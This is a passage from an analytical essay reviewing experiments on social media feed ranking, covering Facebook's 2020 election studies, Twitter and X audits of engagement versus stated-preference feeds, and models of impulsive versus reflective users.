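The estimated effect of deactivation, a reduction of 0.031 SD, would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 49th percentile, a change nobody would notice in conversation. Allcott and colleagues call it small because it is under 4% of the growth since 1978. It also amounts to about a year and a half of that growth, undone in five weeks, and the confidence interval extends to three years of growth. The experiment rules out that five weeks without Facebook would make an American noticeably kinder about the other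 party, but not that Facebook contributes a modest part of the national trend.

Precision also matters for positive findings. A small study's estimate must be large to be statistically significant, so published positive results from small studies tend to be exaggerated.

### The emergency changes to Facebook's ranking

While the chronological experiment was running, Facebook changed the feed the researchers used for comparison. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to its ranking around the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. The published study of the experiment didn't mention them. A chronological feed has no ranking to adjust, so the changes mainly affected the comparison group.

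Bagchi and colleagues used separate data from Meta on views of news links and found that the share going to untrustworthy outlets dropped by about 24% in a period from election day, 3 November, to March 2021. That period overlaps with a little over half of the experiment. They conclude that a considerable part of the ranked feed's apparent advantage may have come from emergency measures that Facebook later withdrew.

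As a rough calculation, suppose people with the normal ranked feed would have seen 100 untrustworthy posts, and the emergency measures cut this to 76. The chronological feed had 69% more than that, or about 128. Without the measures, it would have had 28% more untrustworthy posts than the ranked feed instead of 69%. This correction is too large if the measures applied for only half of the experiment. The 24% drop is also uncertain. Bagchi and colleagues acknowledge that they defined untrustworthy sources differently from the original study, and that a surge of false stories around the election might have hidden an even larger drop. On these figures, the emergency measures exaggerated the ranked feed's advantage but probably didn't create it.

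Guess and colleagues replied that the changes limit how far their results generalise, but not the validity of the comparison. They had warned in their paper that the results might have been different with another ranking system. They are right that the comparison is valid, because users were assigned to feeds at random. The difference between the groups is therefore a real effect of having a chronological feed instead of the one Facebook was running that autumn.

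The study tested Facebook's algorithm while many of its worst tendencies were temporarily suppressed, though most readers took the results as a verdict on the algorithm in general. Facebook had also been moving away from its 2018 formula for months, and it stopped counting the "angry" reaction about a week after the experiment began, so the experiment did not test MSI as the company launched it. A comparison with the 2018 feed might have shown more harm, but nobody can run it now.

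This criticism applies less to the other experiments. The deactivation period ended around election day, so most of it came before the drop that Bagchi and colleagues found. In the experiments on reshares and like-minded sources, both groups had ranked feeds, so the emergency measures presumably applied to both. The measures could still have made a null result more likely by reducing the amount of harmful material in the feed that the researchers could remove.

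*Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* goes further, describing the measures as an intentional change to reduce polarization during data collection. It argues that the original publications' failure to mention them raises fundamental questions about the data. The researchers should have disclosed the changes. But Meta had an obvious reason to act in November 2020 that was unrelated to the study, and Bagchi and colleagues say only that a company could conceivably change its algorithm to look better when it knows that researchers are watching.

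Positive findings are open to the same objection. A company can change its ranking during any outside experiment without telling anyone, and if the change made the comparison feed worse, the researchers' alternative would look better than it was.

### One person's feed and the whole platform

Each experiment changed the feeds of some individuals while their friends, and the publishers and politicians they followed, carried on as before. In simplified form, the effect of ranking on one user's hostility has two parts:

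total effect = effect of her own feed + effect of everyone else having ranked feeds

The collective harms that Narayanan describes would appear in the second part, whether through harsher posts from parties or through friends who read something infuriating in their ranked feeds and bring it up at dinner. Comparing the two groups misses this part because it affects both. Suppose ranking makes people half a degree colder towards the other party through their own feeds and three degrees colder through everyone else's. Abolishing it would make people 3.5 degrees warmer towards the other party, but a perfect experiment on individuals would measure only half a degree.

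In *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025) compare this to testing a power grid. If engineers overload a few substations at random, the rest of the grid compensates and the lights stay on, so overloading seems harmless. If they overload enough substations, the whole grid fails, including the substations they left alone. There is still no difference between the overloaded substations and the others, so the engineers could again conclude that overloading has no effect.

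In the reshare experiment, participants who saw no reshared posts still had friends who saw them, and publishers still wrote headlines to be reshared. Removing reshares for everyone would have changed what publishers had reason to write. In the chronological feed experiment, participants still saw posts that their friends had found in ranked feeds and shared. Iyer notes that the researchers raised this limitation themselves.

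However, the objection shows only that the second part of the effect could exist, not that it is large or harmful. If Facebook switched everyone to a chronological feed, publishers would have a reason to post more often, which they didn't have when only a few thousand participants were switched. Political pages might then flood the feed, and the platform-wide effect of the change could be worse than the individual one.

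People who dismiss the null results on these grounds need separate evidence for the larger effect. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point to studies that compare places that got internet access or took up social media at different times. These studies can detect effects on whole communities, and they fairly consistently link internet access and social media to more polarization, more hate crime and less trust. But they measure the effect of the internet or social media as a whole, so they can't isolate the effect of engagement ranking.

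Bak-Coleman and colleagues' argument also makes it harder to generalise from positive results in individuals to the whole platform. If demoting attacks on the other party makes a few hundred people feel warmer towards that party, the effect on those people is real. But demoting the attacks for everyone might not have the same effect, because the people who write them might learn to phrase them so that the software no longer recognises them.

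### Three months after years on Facebook

By 2020 many participants had been using Facebook for a decade. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare short experiments of this kind to asking long-time users of Duolingo, a language-learning app, to stop for a week. The users would still speak Spanish afterwards, but that wouldn't show that the app had taught them nothing. Similarly, if years of hostile posts had convinced someone that the other party was dangerous, a calmer feed from September to December wouldn't necessarily change their mind, especially with so much election coverage on television.

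Nyhan and colleagues accept that they can't measure effects that built up over years. They checked whether the results differed by how long people had been on Facebook and found no sign that they did, which is weak evidence against slow accumulation. But even the newest users lived among many people who had been on Facebook for years, and the feed may already have had its full effect on long-time users.

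For ethical reasons, Nyhan and colleagues reduced like-minded content instead of increasing it, and they acknowledge that an increase might raise polarization more than a decrease lowers it. A later experiment on X directly tested whether the direction of the change matters by switching the algorithm on for some users and off for others.

Piccardi and colleagues found an effect after about a week, so their experiment wasn't too short to detect one. But they didn't test whether the effect lasted. It could fade as people get used to the new feed, or grow if they keep it.

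Very few of the people invited also agreed to take part. Of the 14.6 million Facebook users who saw the invitation to the feed experiments, 1.3% consented. For the Facebook deactivation experiment, Meta invited 10.6 million people, and about 0.5% consented and were willing to deactivate their accounts. The researchers weighted the results to match Facebook users on characteristics such as party and education, but they couldn't weight for traits they hadn't measured. Someone who argued about the election on Facebook every night in October 2020, and wouldn't have stopped for $150, isn't in the data. If the feed does most of its harm to people like that, the experiments would miss it. Studies with positive findings also rely on volunteers, whose hostility may be unusually easy to reduce.

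In *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?*, the political scientist Kevin Munger argues that nobody can replicate the 2020 experiments because the platforms no longer exist in that form. Researchers gave people a chronological Instagram feed before Instagram, responding to TikTok, made its ordinary feed far more algorithmic in the summer of 2021. Facebook changed too. Talaga and colleagues found a steep fall in reactions to news after 2021, which suggests that Facebook's feed soon contained much less of the material the experiments were about. A larger sample would not solve this problem, and a positive result from the same autumn would be equally out of date.

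## What X's engagement feed selects and what its users say they want

The 2020 experiments measured people's attitudes after weeks on a different feed. Asking users about the posts a ranking picked for them is a more direct test of whether engagement is a good proxy for what they value. Researchers did this on Twitter a few months before it became X.

### Two feeds for the same user

Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users for their audit in February 2023. Each participant installed a browser extension that copied the first ten tweets from their ranked feed while an overlay hid them. At the same time, the researchers downloaded the ten newest tweets from accounts the participant followed. Participants then read all the tweets in random order and answered the same questions about each one: how angry, anxious, sad or happy the author was, how the tweet made them feel, and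 whether it was about a political or social issue. If it was, they also said which way it leaned, whether it expressed hostility towards the other side, and whether it made them feel better or worse about people on the left and on the right. Finally, they said whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it. Some people took part more than once, which gave the researchers 1,730 pairs of feeds.

Each user rated both of her feeds, so differences between users can't explain the results. The researchers registered their 26 outcomes in advance, and the significant findings remained significant after a strict correction for testing so many outcomes.

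Tweets in the ranked feed expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed (0.47 SD), were more partisan (0.24 SD) and contained more out-group hostility (0.24 SD). Among political tweets, the difference in anger was 0.75 SD. Readers felt angrier after reading the ranked tweets (0.27 SD) but also a little happier (0.12 SD). They felt worse about the other political side (0.17 SD) and slightly better about their own (0.08 SD).

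According to the raw figures in the supplement by Milli and colleagues, hostile tweets made up 8.5% of the average chronological feed and 11.6% of the average ranked one, or about one extra hostile tweet in every 32. Someone who reads 30 tweets in a session, the average in another study they cite, would see about one more hostile tweet per session with the ranked feed. The definition of hostility was broad, and mild frustration with a senator counted as much as a threat. After reading a political tweet, users said they felt worse about the other side 38% of the time with the ranked feed and 34% of the time with the chronological one. These figures describe momentary reactions to single tweets, not lasting views of the other party.

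Users' answers about which tweets they wanted count against the ranking only for political tweets. Across all tweets, users wanted 65% of those in the ranked feed and 63% of those in the chronological feed, rejected 13% of each, and rated the ranked feed's tweets slightly higher on average (by 0.06 SD). Among political tweets, they wanted 56% of the ranked feed's selection, still a majority, compared with 60% of the chronological feed's. They also rejected more of the ranked feed's political tweets (22% against 16%) and rated them 0.18 SD lower on average.

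Twitter's own experiments had already shown that the ranking raised engagement, but it barely raised the share of tweets that users said they wanted. If we measure users' welfare by their stated preferences and compare the ranking with a chronological feed, the audit is evidence of proxy failure for political tweets but not for the feed as a whole.

Engagement ranking may not explain all of the difference, either. Elon Musk, Twitter's owner, appeared 1,387 times in the ranked feeds and 151 times in the chronological ones. If every feed contained ten tweets, he wrote about 8% of the tweets in the ranked feeds. During the study, the newsletter Platformer alleged that Twitter had deployed code to boost his tweets, which he denied. Such a boost would be separate from engagement ranking, and because more than three quarters of the participants leaned left, it could account for some of the political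 tweets they didn't want.

The chronological feeds were full of posts from news outlets, which post all day. Reuters appeared 532 times in them and 14 times in the ranked feeds. Some of the gap in anger probably exists because wire services express less anger than people sharing their opinions. This is still an effect of the ranking, but the gap might have been smaller if the chronological feeds had been made up of friends' posts.

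Readers' own politics could also have biased their judgments of who was angry or hostile. As a check, the researchers asked GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, the same questions about authors' emotions and hostility. Using its answers, they found a similar effect on hostility (0.25 SD) and an even larger one on anger in political tweets.

### A feed of the tweets people asked for

Milli and colleagues then used the answers to build an alternative feed for each user. A tweet scored 1 if the user wanted tweets like it, 0 if she was indifferent and −1 if she didn't want them. The ten highest-scoring tweets from her two feeds became her stated-preference feed, with ties broken at random. In another version, the researchers took half a point off any hostile tweet. A hostile tweet that the user wanted scored 0.5, so it ranked below the non-hostile tweets she wanted but above any she was indifferent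 to.

| Average per user | Chronological | Engagement | Stated preference | Stated preference, hostile tweets docked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile tweets | 8.5% | 11.6% | 9.3% | 5.4% |
| Author's anger (0 to 4) | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Reader's happiness (0 to 4) | 0.94 | 1.03 | 1.25 | 1.28 |
| Feeling about the other side (−2 to 2) | −0.108 | −0.147 | −0.132 | −0.101 |
| Wants tweets like this (−1 to 1) | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.90 |

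The stated-preference feed had less anger and hostility than the engagement feed and left readers happier, but it was slightly more hostile than the chronological feed. The researchers found no significant difference between the stated-preference and engagement feeds in how readers felt about the other political side.

Users objected mainly to attacks on their own side. Tweets hostile to the reader's opponents made up 34% of political tweets in the engagement feed and 33% in the stated-preference feed. Almost all of the stated-preference feed's improvement came from removing tweets by the other side and tweets that attacked the reader's side. That feed therefore had the largest share of political tweets that agreed with the reader, which could reinforce existing beliefs. Lowering the scores of hostile tweets halved attacks on opponents to 17% of political tweets, and users still got just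 as much of what they had asked for.

The study's design helps explain why that last result looks so good. Users wanted nearly two thirds of the tweets, and two or three tweets typically appeared in both feeds, so the average user wanted about 11 of roughly 18 distinct tweets. That was more than the feed could hold, so the researchers could often leave out a hostile tweet and still fill its place with one the user wanted. If they had asked how much users wanted each tweet, they might have found that users preferred some of the omitted tweets to their replacements. The researchers also used the same answers to rank the tweets and to judge the result, whereas a company would have to predict those answers for tweets that nobody has rated. The pool was also tiny, and engagement ranking had chosen about half of it. Milli and colleagues suggest that users might welcome civil posts from the other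 side if the pool contained more of them.

### The values that X's ranking favors

Epstein and colleagues compared X's ranking with users' basic values, which are broader than preferences for particular posts. In September and October 2024, they surveyed 715 American X users about 19 values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's scale, such as caring, tradition, personal achievement and concern for nature. A browser extension collected posts from the accounts each user followed and from their ranked "For You" feed. A language model that the researchers had trained on people's judgments then labelled the values each post expressed.

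They next estimated how much each value raised or lowered the chance that a post from a followed account would appear in the ranked feed. Obedience to rules, tradition and the security of society raised it the most. Care for others and dependability lowered it the most, and concern for humanity and for nature also lowered it.

The researchers used a rank correlation to compare this pattern with users' own values. The correlation is 1 if the ranking favors values in the same order as the user does, −1 if the order is reversed, and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

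| Average correlation with users' own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values the ranking favored | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| Posts the user liked | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Posts the user reposted | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Posts the user replied to | −0.070 | 0.056 |

Across all users, people's own values correlated negatively (−0.150) with the values the ranking favored. Their values correlated positively (0.302) with those in posts from the accounts they followed, so people had chosen accounts that suited them and the ranking favored the posts that suited them less. A preregistered replication found nearly the same result for Democrats (−0.199), but a small positive correlation for Republicans (0.037). The evidence is therefore stronger that X's ranking favored values at odds with Democrats' than that it worked against all users' values.

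The correlations are also weak, and the one for Republicans is close to zero. The description of the method suggests that the estimates of what the ranking favored come from one model for all users. If so, they show that X as a whole favored values more common among Republicans, but not that the system had learned something different, and wrong, about each Democrat.

The researchers propose that replies explain this. People liked and reposted posts that fitted their values, but the posts they replied to fitted much less well, and those Democrats replied to clashed slightly with their values. If a ranking algorithm counts an angry reply as interest, it shows the user more posts like the one she objected to.

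Replies made up only 6.8% of the users' recorded actions, but X's weights could give them a much larger share of the ranking score. In code that Twitter published in 2023, a predicted reply could count up to 27 times as much as a predicted like. At that weight, if 7 of every 100 actions were replies and the rest were likes, replies would contribute about two thirds of the total score (189 of 282 points).

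But the evidence on replies is thin. The researchers recorded 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people over 24 hours, and only about 65 of these (6.8%) were replies. They say the explanation still needs to be tested in an experiment. Epstein told 404 Media that Democrats might see more posts they dislike because X has more right-wing content, or might be more inclined to argue with such posts. The study can't distinguish between these two explanations. Stanford HAI's account of the study goes further than the data when it says users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. That isn't true of likes and reposts, which made up over 90% of the recorded actions.

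Users may also want to see posts that conflict with their values. Someone who values caring most may still want to read posts about crime in her city, which a model could label as expressing a concern for security. In the 2023 audit, users wanted the ranked tweets slightly more often than the chronological ones, even though the ranked feed was angrier. The Epstein study compared the ranking with what people consider important in life, but most people also open X for other reasons.

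### An impulsive self and a reflective one

People may also keep using a feed they wouldn't choose on reflection. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares this to a party guest who empties a bowl of potato chips. She may love chips, or she may wish somebody would take the bowl away. A host who sees the empty bowl and refills it to please her could be making things worse.

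In their model, a user has a reflective self and an impulsive self. The reflective self decides whether to open the app. Each post is worth v to her until she has had enough, and reading it costs her W, the value of whatever else she could be doing. After each post, the chance that she still wants more is q, so on average she wants 1/(1 − q) posts. The impulsive self responds only to the post on the screen. With probability p, that post draws her on to the next one before she has decided anything. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content. Once she has had enough, she can leave only when a post fails to draw her on, and on average she reads another p/(1 − p) posts that are worth nothing to her. This gives:

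posts read = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

Suppose a user gains 2 from each post she wants, gains nothing from any extra post, and loses 1 for every post she sees. Each post she wants then leaves her better off by 1, and each extra post leaves her worse off by 1.

| Feed | Posts she wants | Chance that a post draws her on | Extra posts | Posts read | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
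| Original | 10 | 0.50 | 1 | 11 | 9 |
| More tempting | 10 | 0.80 | 4 | 14 | 6 |
| More interesting | 13 | 0.50 | 1 | 14 | 12 |
| As tempting as she will tolerate | 10 | 0.91 | 10 | 20 | 0 |

A company that changes the original feed and sees a user's reading rise from 11 posts to 14 can't tell whether her benefit has risen from 9 to 12 or fallen from 9 to 6. If the company keeps making the feed more tempting, her reading climbs to 20 posts and her benefit falls to zero. If the feed becomes more tempting still, her reflective self stops opening the app. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever only the temptation changes, the feed with the most use gives the user zero benefit. The company would see use grow steadily and then collapse, with no warning in the length of her sessions.

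This can happen even when a company wants only to benefit its users, as the company in the model does. It goes wrong because it takes their behavior as evidence of what they want. Temptation isn't the only reason people might use a platform more without benefiting more. A ten-part video series that teaches what one short video could have taught will keep people watching longer, even if their self-control never lapses.

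Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that a company look at how many people come as well as how long they stay, because a feed that hooks some users will drive others away. Facebook's 2018 change did reasonably well by this test, since according to the company's internal notes it increased the number of daily users. But people may also open Facebook because their friends are there, whatever they think of the feed.

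The model explains only some of the evidence from Twitter. If the ranking had mainly exploited impulses, users who stopped to consider each tweet should have turned against the hostile ones. They did reject attacks on their own side, but they wanted attacks on their opponents about as often as the ranked feed showed them. Milli and colleagues contrast this with earlier research on Facebook, in which engagement ranking favored posts from people of the user's own race or religion more than a ranking by stated preference did. They suggest that favoring one's own side in politics may be more deliberate. People can also reply to an opponent deliberately. Someone who spends ten minutes correcting a false claim may not regret it and still not want to see ten more false claims tomorrow. In that case her behavior is consistent with her wishes, but the ranking wrongly treats it as a sign that she wants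 more such posts.

### Surveys are proxies too

People may give survey answers that flatter them, and they may also say they would do something that they wouldn't do if it took money or effort. Economists call the second problem hypothetical bias. According to *Combining stated and revealed preferences* (2025), they long rejected stated preferences almost entirely because of it and relied on behavior instead. They now use surveys more, especially for preferences that are hard to observe in behavior or test in experiments.

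The Twitter audit is less exposed to hypothetical bias than many surveys because users answered about a tweet they had just read. They still gave up nothing by rejecting an angry tweet that they would have stopped to read at home. If embarrassment had shaped the answers, users would probably have hidden their taste for insults, but they readily admitted to wanting tweets that attacked the other side.

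A harder problem is that people's answers depend on which question they are asked. In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) trained models to predict which news articles a person would "actually" want to read and which they would "ideally" want to read. In an experiment with 6,488 people, they recommended each person an "actual" article, an "ideal" article or a random one. They then had everyone read the recommended article, whether or not they had chosen to. The table gives the results for the 2,504 people whose "actual" and "ideal" recommendations differed.

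| | "Actual" preference | "Ideal" preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed it (out of 7) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it (out of 7) | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent (out of 7) | 3.87 | 4.26 |

The "ideal" models were more likely to recommend personal finance tips, while the "actual" models were more likely to recommend a celebrity paternity scandal. People who got "ideal" recommendations were also willing to pay more for the service and somewhat more inclined to use it again. These results are good evidence that the feed with the most clicks needn't be the one people value most. They support Kleinberg and colleagues' central idea better than the Twitter audit does.

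But enjoyment is part of a good life, and people enjoyed the "actual" recommendations more. The higher ratings for feeling better off may also partly reflect what people had already told the researchers. Someone who thinks she ought to read about pensions will probably feel better off after doing so, whether or not she saves another dollar. To show that she was better off, the researchers would have needed to track her savings for months.

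Stated preferences predict more when they are specific. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compares what people said they wanted from chatbots with the answers they rewarded. On average, people's general priorities had almost no relation to how much they rewarded the text features designed to represent those priorities, but their requests about length did reflect how much length mattered to them. If social media works the same way, asking someone about a particular tweet should reveal more about the feed she wants than asking whether she values tradition. Epstein told 404 Media that a feed in which everything matched the user's values would be "a very scary and dark reality".

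These objections are good reasons not to maximise a survey score instead of engagement. They are a much weaker defence of engagement, which has the same faults and others. Kleinberg and colleagues propose using surveys mainly as a check, since even a few answers can show whether the changes that raise engagement tend to lower satisfaction. A company could also ask people how long they had meant to stay. In the example above, the user of the more tempting feed would say she had meant to read ten posts, when she had read 14. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that even this measure would make a poor target, because a person who never opens the app has no regrets about using it.

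In the Twitter audit, the stated-preference feed gave users nearly everything they had asked for, but it left them feeling worse about the other side than the chronological feed did (by 0.10 SD). Only the version that penalized hostile tweets avoided this, and the researchers, not the users, chose to add that penalty.

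## Whether X's feed changes political feelings and opinions

Participants in the 2023 Twitter audit rated each tweet just after reading it, so the reactions they reported may not have lasted. Two field experiments on X looked for effects that lasted until a later survey, and their results seem to conflict. Piccardi and colleagues changed how much hostile political content people saw for a week in 2024, and people's warmth towards the other party changed by about two degrees. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, moved people between X's ranked and chronological feeds for seven weeks in 2023. They found no detectable effect on hostility between the parties, but people who switched to the ranked feed moved to the right on several political issues.

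### Moving hostile posts up and down

Piccardi and colleagues first needed a way to recognise posts likely to set people against the other party. From earlier research on threats to democracy they took eight attitudes:

- dislike of the other party's supporters
- support for undemocratic practices
- support for partisan violence
- support for undemocratic candidates
- opposition to cooperation between the parties
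- distrust of people in general
- unwillingness to mix with the other party's supporters
- rejection of facts that favor the other side

A browser extension intercepted each batch of about 35 posts before it reached the user's screen. A small classifier picked out the political posts, and the language model GPT-3.5 checked each of them for the eight attitudes. The researchers counted a post as hostile if it expressed at least four.

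A post like "Don't live near Republicans, don't work with them and don't believe their crime figures" would probably meet that threshold, even though it doesn't mention violence. About a third of the political posts in participants' feeds counted as hostile. These hostile posts made up 10.6% of all the posts they saw. In earlier tests, the model's labels had matched those of trained annotators about as closely as the annotators' labels matched each other.

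The 1,256 participants all identified with one of the two parties, used X in a desktop browser and had feeds in which at least 5% of posts were political. They took part in July and August 2024, when, according to Northeastern Global News' *New research reveals algorithms’ hidden political power*, Donald Trump survived an assassination attempt and Joe Biden withdrew from the presidential race. For the first three days the extension only recorded what people saw, and for the next seven it reordered their feeds.

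The researchers ran two experiments, each with its own control group. In one, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed without deleting any. In the other, it added hostile posts that X had recently recommended to other participants with the same politics. Short surveys that looked like posts appeared in the feed from time to time, and everyone who finished took a longer survey the day after the experiment ended.

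| Difference from the control group | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| People in the experiment | 727 | 529 |
| Hostile posts seen | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party, day after (0 to 100) | +2.11 | −2.48 |
| Warmth towards the other party, in the feed (0 to 100) | +3.24 | −2.56 |
| Anger, in the feed (0 to 100) | −5.05 | +5.13 |
| Sadness, in the feed (0 to 100) | −3.68 | +4.38 |

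Democrats and Republicans responded similarly. About three quarters of participants said they hadn't noticed the extension affecting their experience, so they probably weren't just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

The size of the effect is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the warming of 2.11 degrees runs from 0.15 to 4.06, and the one for the cooling is slightly wider. An experiment this imprecise would fail to detect a true effect of two degrees about half the time, so the true effect may well be smaller than the estimate. The direction is much more certain, because if hostile posts had no effect, two independent experiments would produce results this strong in the predicted directions less than once in a thousand attempts.

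The two effects are also oddly similar, given how different the treatments were. The average participant viewed 158 posts a day, of which about 17 would have been hostile. On that basis, the first experiment removed about 15 hostile posts a day and the second added only about four. Each added post may have had a stronger effect, because the extension chose from the 100 most hostile posts available and took them from the feeds of people on the reader's own side. The first few hostile posts of the day may also have most of the effect, or the wide margins of error may hide a real difference between the two results.

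The changes in anger and sadness seem to have been brief. When the final survey asked how often people had felt each emotion during the week, the groups didn't differ significantly. Less anger in the moment also doesn't necessarily mean that people are better off. In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) hid toxic posts and comments from randomly chosen users for six weeks and found that symptoms of anxiety and depression worsened by 0.15 SD. This is one result from 664 people, and the researchers filtered toxic material in general rather than partisan hostility.

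Accounts differ on whether people used X less when they saw fewer hostile posts. The 2024 version of the Piccardi study reports no significant changes in visits, time spent, likes or reposts. People shown fewer hostile posts liked 4.2% of the posts they viewed, compared with 5.0% in the control group, but this difference could be due to chance. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, which covers the version published in *Science* in 2025, reports that people shown fewer hostile posts spent less time on X and liked fewer posts. A drop in use would be consistent with *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025), which found that hiding toxic content on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks reduced time spent and advertising impressions. If use does fall, a company that judged its ranking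 by engagement alone would have a reason, though perhaps a small one, to leave hostile posts where they were in the feed.

### What the experiment says about X's ranking

The control groups had X's ordinary ranked feed, so the experiment shows that moving most of the hostile posts in that feed out of sight would leave people warmer towards the other party. X could build such a feed, because a university team did it from outside the company with a delay of about three seconds. One condition for proxy failure is that an available alternative does better, and this feed meets it for relations between the parties, at least over a week.

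The experiment by Piccardi and colleagues doesn't show that optimising engagement caused the harm, because hostile posts would appear under other rankings too. The experiment removed 91% of hostile posts, whereas switching to a chronological feed would have removed only about 27%, based on figures from the 2023 audit by Milli and colleagues. If warmth changes in proportion to the number of hostile posts, the chronological feed would make people about 0.6 degrees warmer (2.11 × 27/91), compared with 2.11 degrees in the experiment.

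This estimate is crude because the two studies defined hostility differently, and the experiment that added posts suggests that the effect may not be proportional. Still, turning off X's ranking would probably produce a change of less than two degrees.

### Switching the whole ranking on or off

Gauthier and colleagues tested the ranking itself by comparing the two feeds X let users choose between, a ranked one called "For you" and a chronological one called "Following". Through the polling company YouGov, they recruited 4,965 Americans who used X at least several times a month. Before the experiment, 76% of participants used the ranked feed, which was the default, and the rest used the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. About 85% said they had kept to it always or most of the time.

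Some people therefore switched feeds and others kept the one they had. The researchers could measure the effect of switching the ranking on among the 1,206 who started on the chronological feed, and the effect of switching it off among the 3,759 who started on the ranked feed. The table gives the effects in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Ranking switched on | Ranking switched off |
|---|---|---|
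| Engagement | +0.14 | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 (not significant) |
| Belief that investigating Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin attitudes to the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 (not significant) |
| All political opinions combined | +0.12 | +0.02 (not significant) |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Low well-being | +0.03 (not significant) | +0.01 (not significant) |

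In raw figures, 25.2% of those who switched the ranking on called the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Those who switched were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Volodymyr Zelensky, Ukraine's president. The changes appeared mainly among Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to compare political groups reliably.

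In these results, compared with a chronological feed, X's ranking raised engagement, the proxy, without measurably harming well-being or relations between the parties. A move to the right isn't a harm in itself, since someone who comes to care more about inflation is no worse off for it. People might well object to a company's software changing their opinions when they only wanted to see what was new, but none of the survey measures would capture that objection.

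### Why one experiment found more hostility and the other didn't

The dose probably explains much of the difference. If the ratings people give the other party have a standard deviation of 20 degrees, the predicted effect of 0.6 degrees is 0.03 SD. The published p-value implies a margin of error of roughly ±0.035 SD for Gauthier and colleagues' estimate of the effect of switching the ranking on. The effect predicted from the Piccardi result is therefore just small enough that it could go undetected.

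Switching between feeds also changed many things besides any change in hostility, including how much entertainment and news people saw. Gauthier and colleagues captured the first 100 posts that people would see in each feed. Entertainment accounts supplied 52% of posts in the ranked feed and 42% in the chronological one, while news organisations supplied 11% of the ranked feed and 27% of the chronological one. Seeing more entertainment and less news could offset some of the effect of angrier political posts. The researchers labelled posts by political leaning and type of account, so their data don't show whether the ranked feed was more hostile, or by how much.

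Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, made a similar point in Science Media Centre Spain's *Independent research shows that X's (Twitter's) algorithm can influence political polarisation*. He argues that experiments that change how much people see of each side often have little effect, while those that target animosity have a measurable one. This would also fit the null results from Facebook in 2020, where the treatment aimed at like-minded sources barely changed how uncivil the feed was.

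The studies also measured different things. In their final survey, Piccardi and colleagues asked how warmly people felt towards the other party but not towards their own, so they couldn't measure the gap between the two. Gauthier and colleagues did measure the gap, but their main result combines it with partisanship in an index. Few people change parties over a summer, so the index could hide a small change in feelings. Their policy questions were more likely to pick up a change, because people's views on a current war or a criminal investigation are less settled than their party loyalties. Piccardi and colleagues' survey had no policy questions, so it would have missed a similar shift in opinions.

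Duration is a weaker explanation. The effect on warmth that Piccardi and colleagues found might have faded within seven weeks. But *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings on 9,386 people for six months and found that affective polarization fell by 0.03 SD on average, including a 1.5-degree narrowing of the gap between the parties. Changes in ranking can evidently affect feelings about the parties over much longer than a week, though the average effect was small.

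Finally, the 2024 experiment took place during a presidential campaign, among committed partisans with a lot of politics in their feeds, while the other took place a year earlier and included independents. Either difference could have made hostile posts matter more in 2024.

### Why switching the ranking off changed so little

Switching the ranking on had a significant effect and switching it off did not, and this asymmetry looks real rather than an accident of sample size. If switching it off simply undid the effect of switching it on, people's opinions should have moved about 0.12 SD to the left. They moved 0.02 SD to the right, and the estimate is precise enough to rule out a leftward shift of more than about 0.03 SD.

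Gauthier and colleagues attribute this to whom people followed. The ranked feed showed more posts by political activists (27% of posts, compared with 22% in the chronological feed), including many whom the user didn't follow. People who switched the ranking on then followed more conservative activists, by 0.18 SD. Posts from those accounts would still appear if the user returned to a chronological feed. After seven weeks, the chronological feeds of people who had switched the ranking on contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. People who switched the ranking off kept following much the same kinds of accounts as before.

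In simplified form:

effect of switching on = effect of the ranking while it runs + effect of accounts followed because of it

effect of switching off = −(effect of the ranking while it runs)

For political opinions, the estimates give 0.12 SD for the first line and about zero for the second, so nearly all of the effect would come from the followed accounts. Researchers who only switched the ranking off would find almost no effect and could easily conclude that the ranking had never mattered.

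The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it has gaps. The researchers had lists of followed accounts for fewer than half of the people who started on the chronological feed. They also didn't assign anyone to follow activists, so they can't show that following activists changed people's opinions. And the ranking promoted liberal and conservative activists about equally (by 3.1 and 2.8 percentage points), yet the number of activists people followed rose only for conservative ones. Perhaps liberal users of the chronological feed already followed the activists they liked.

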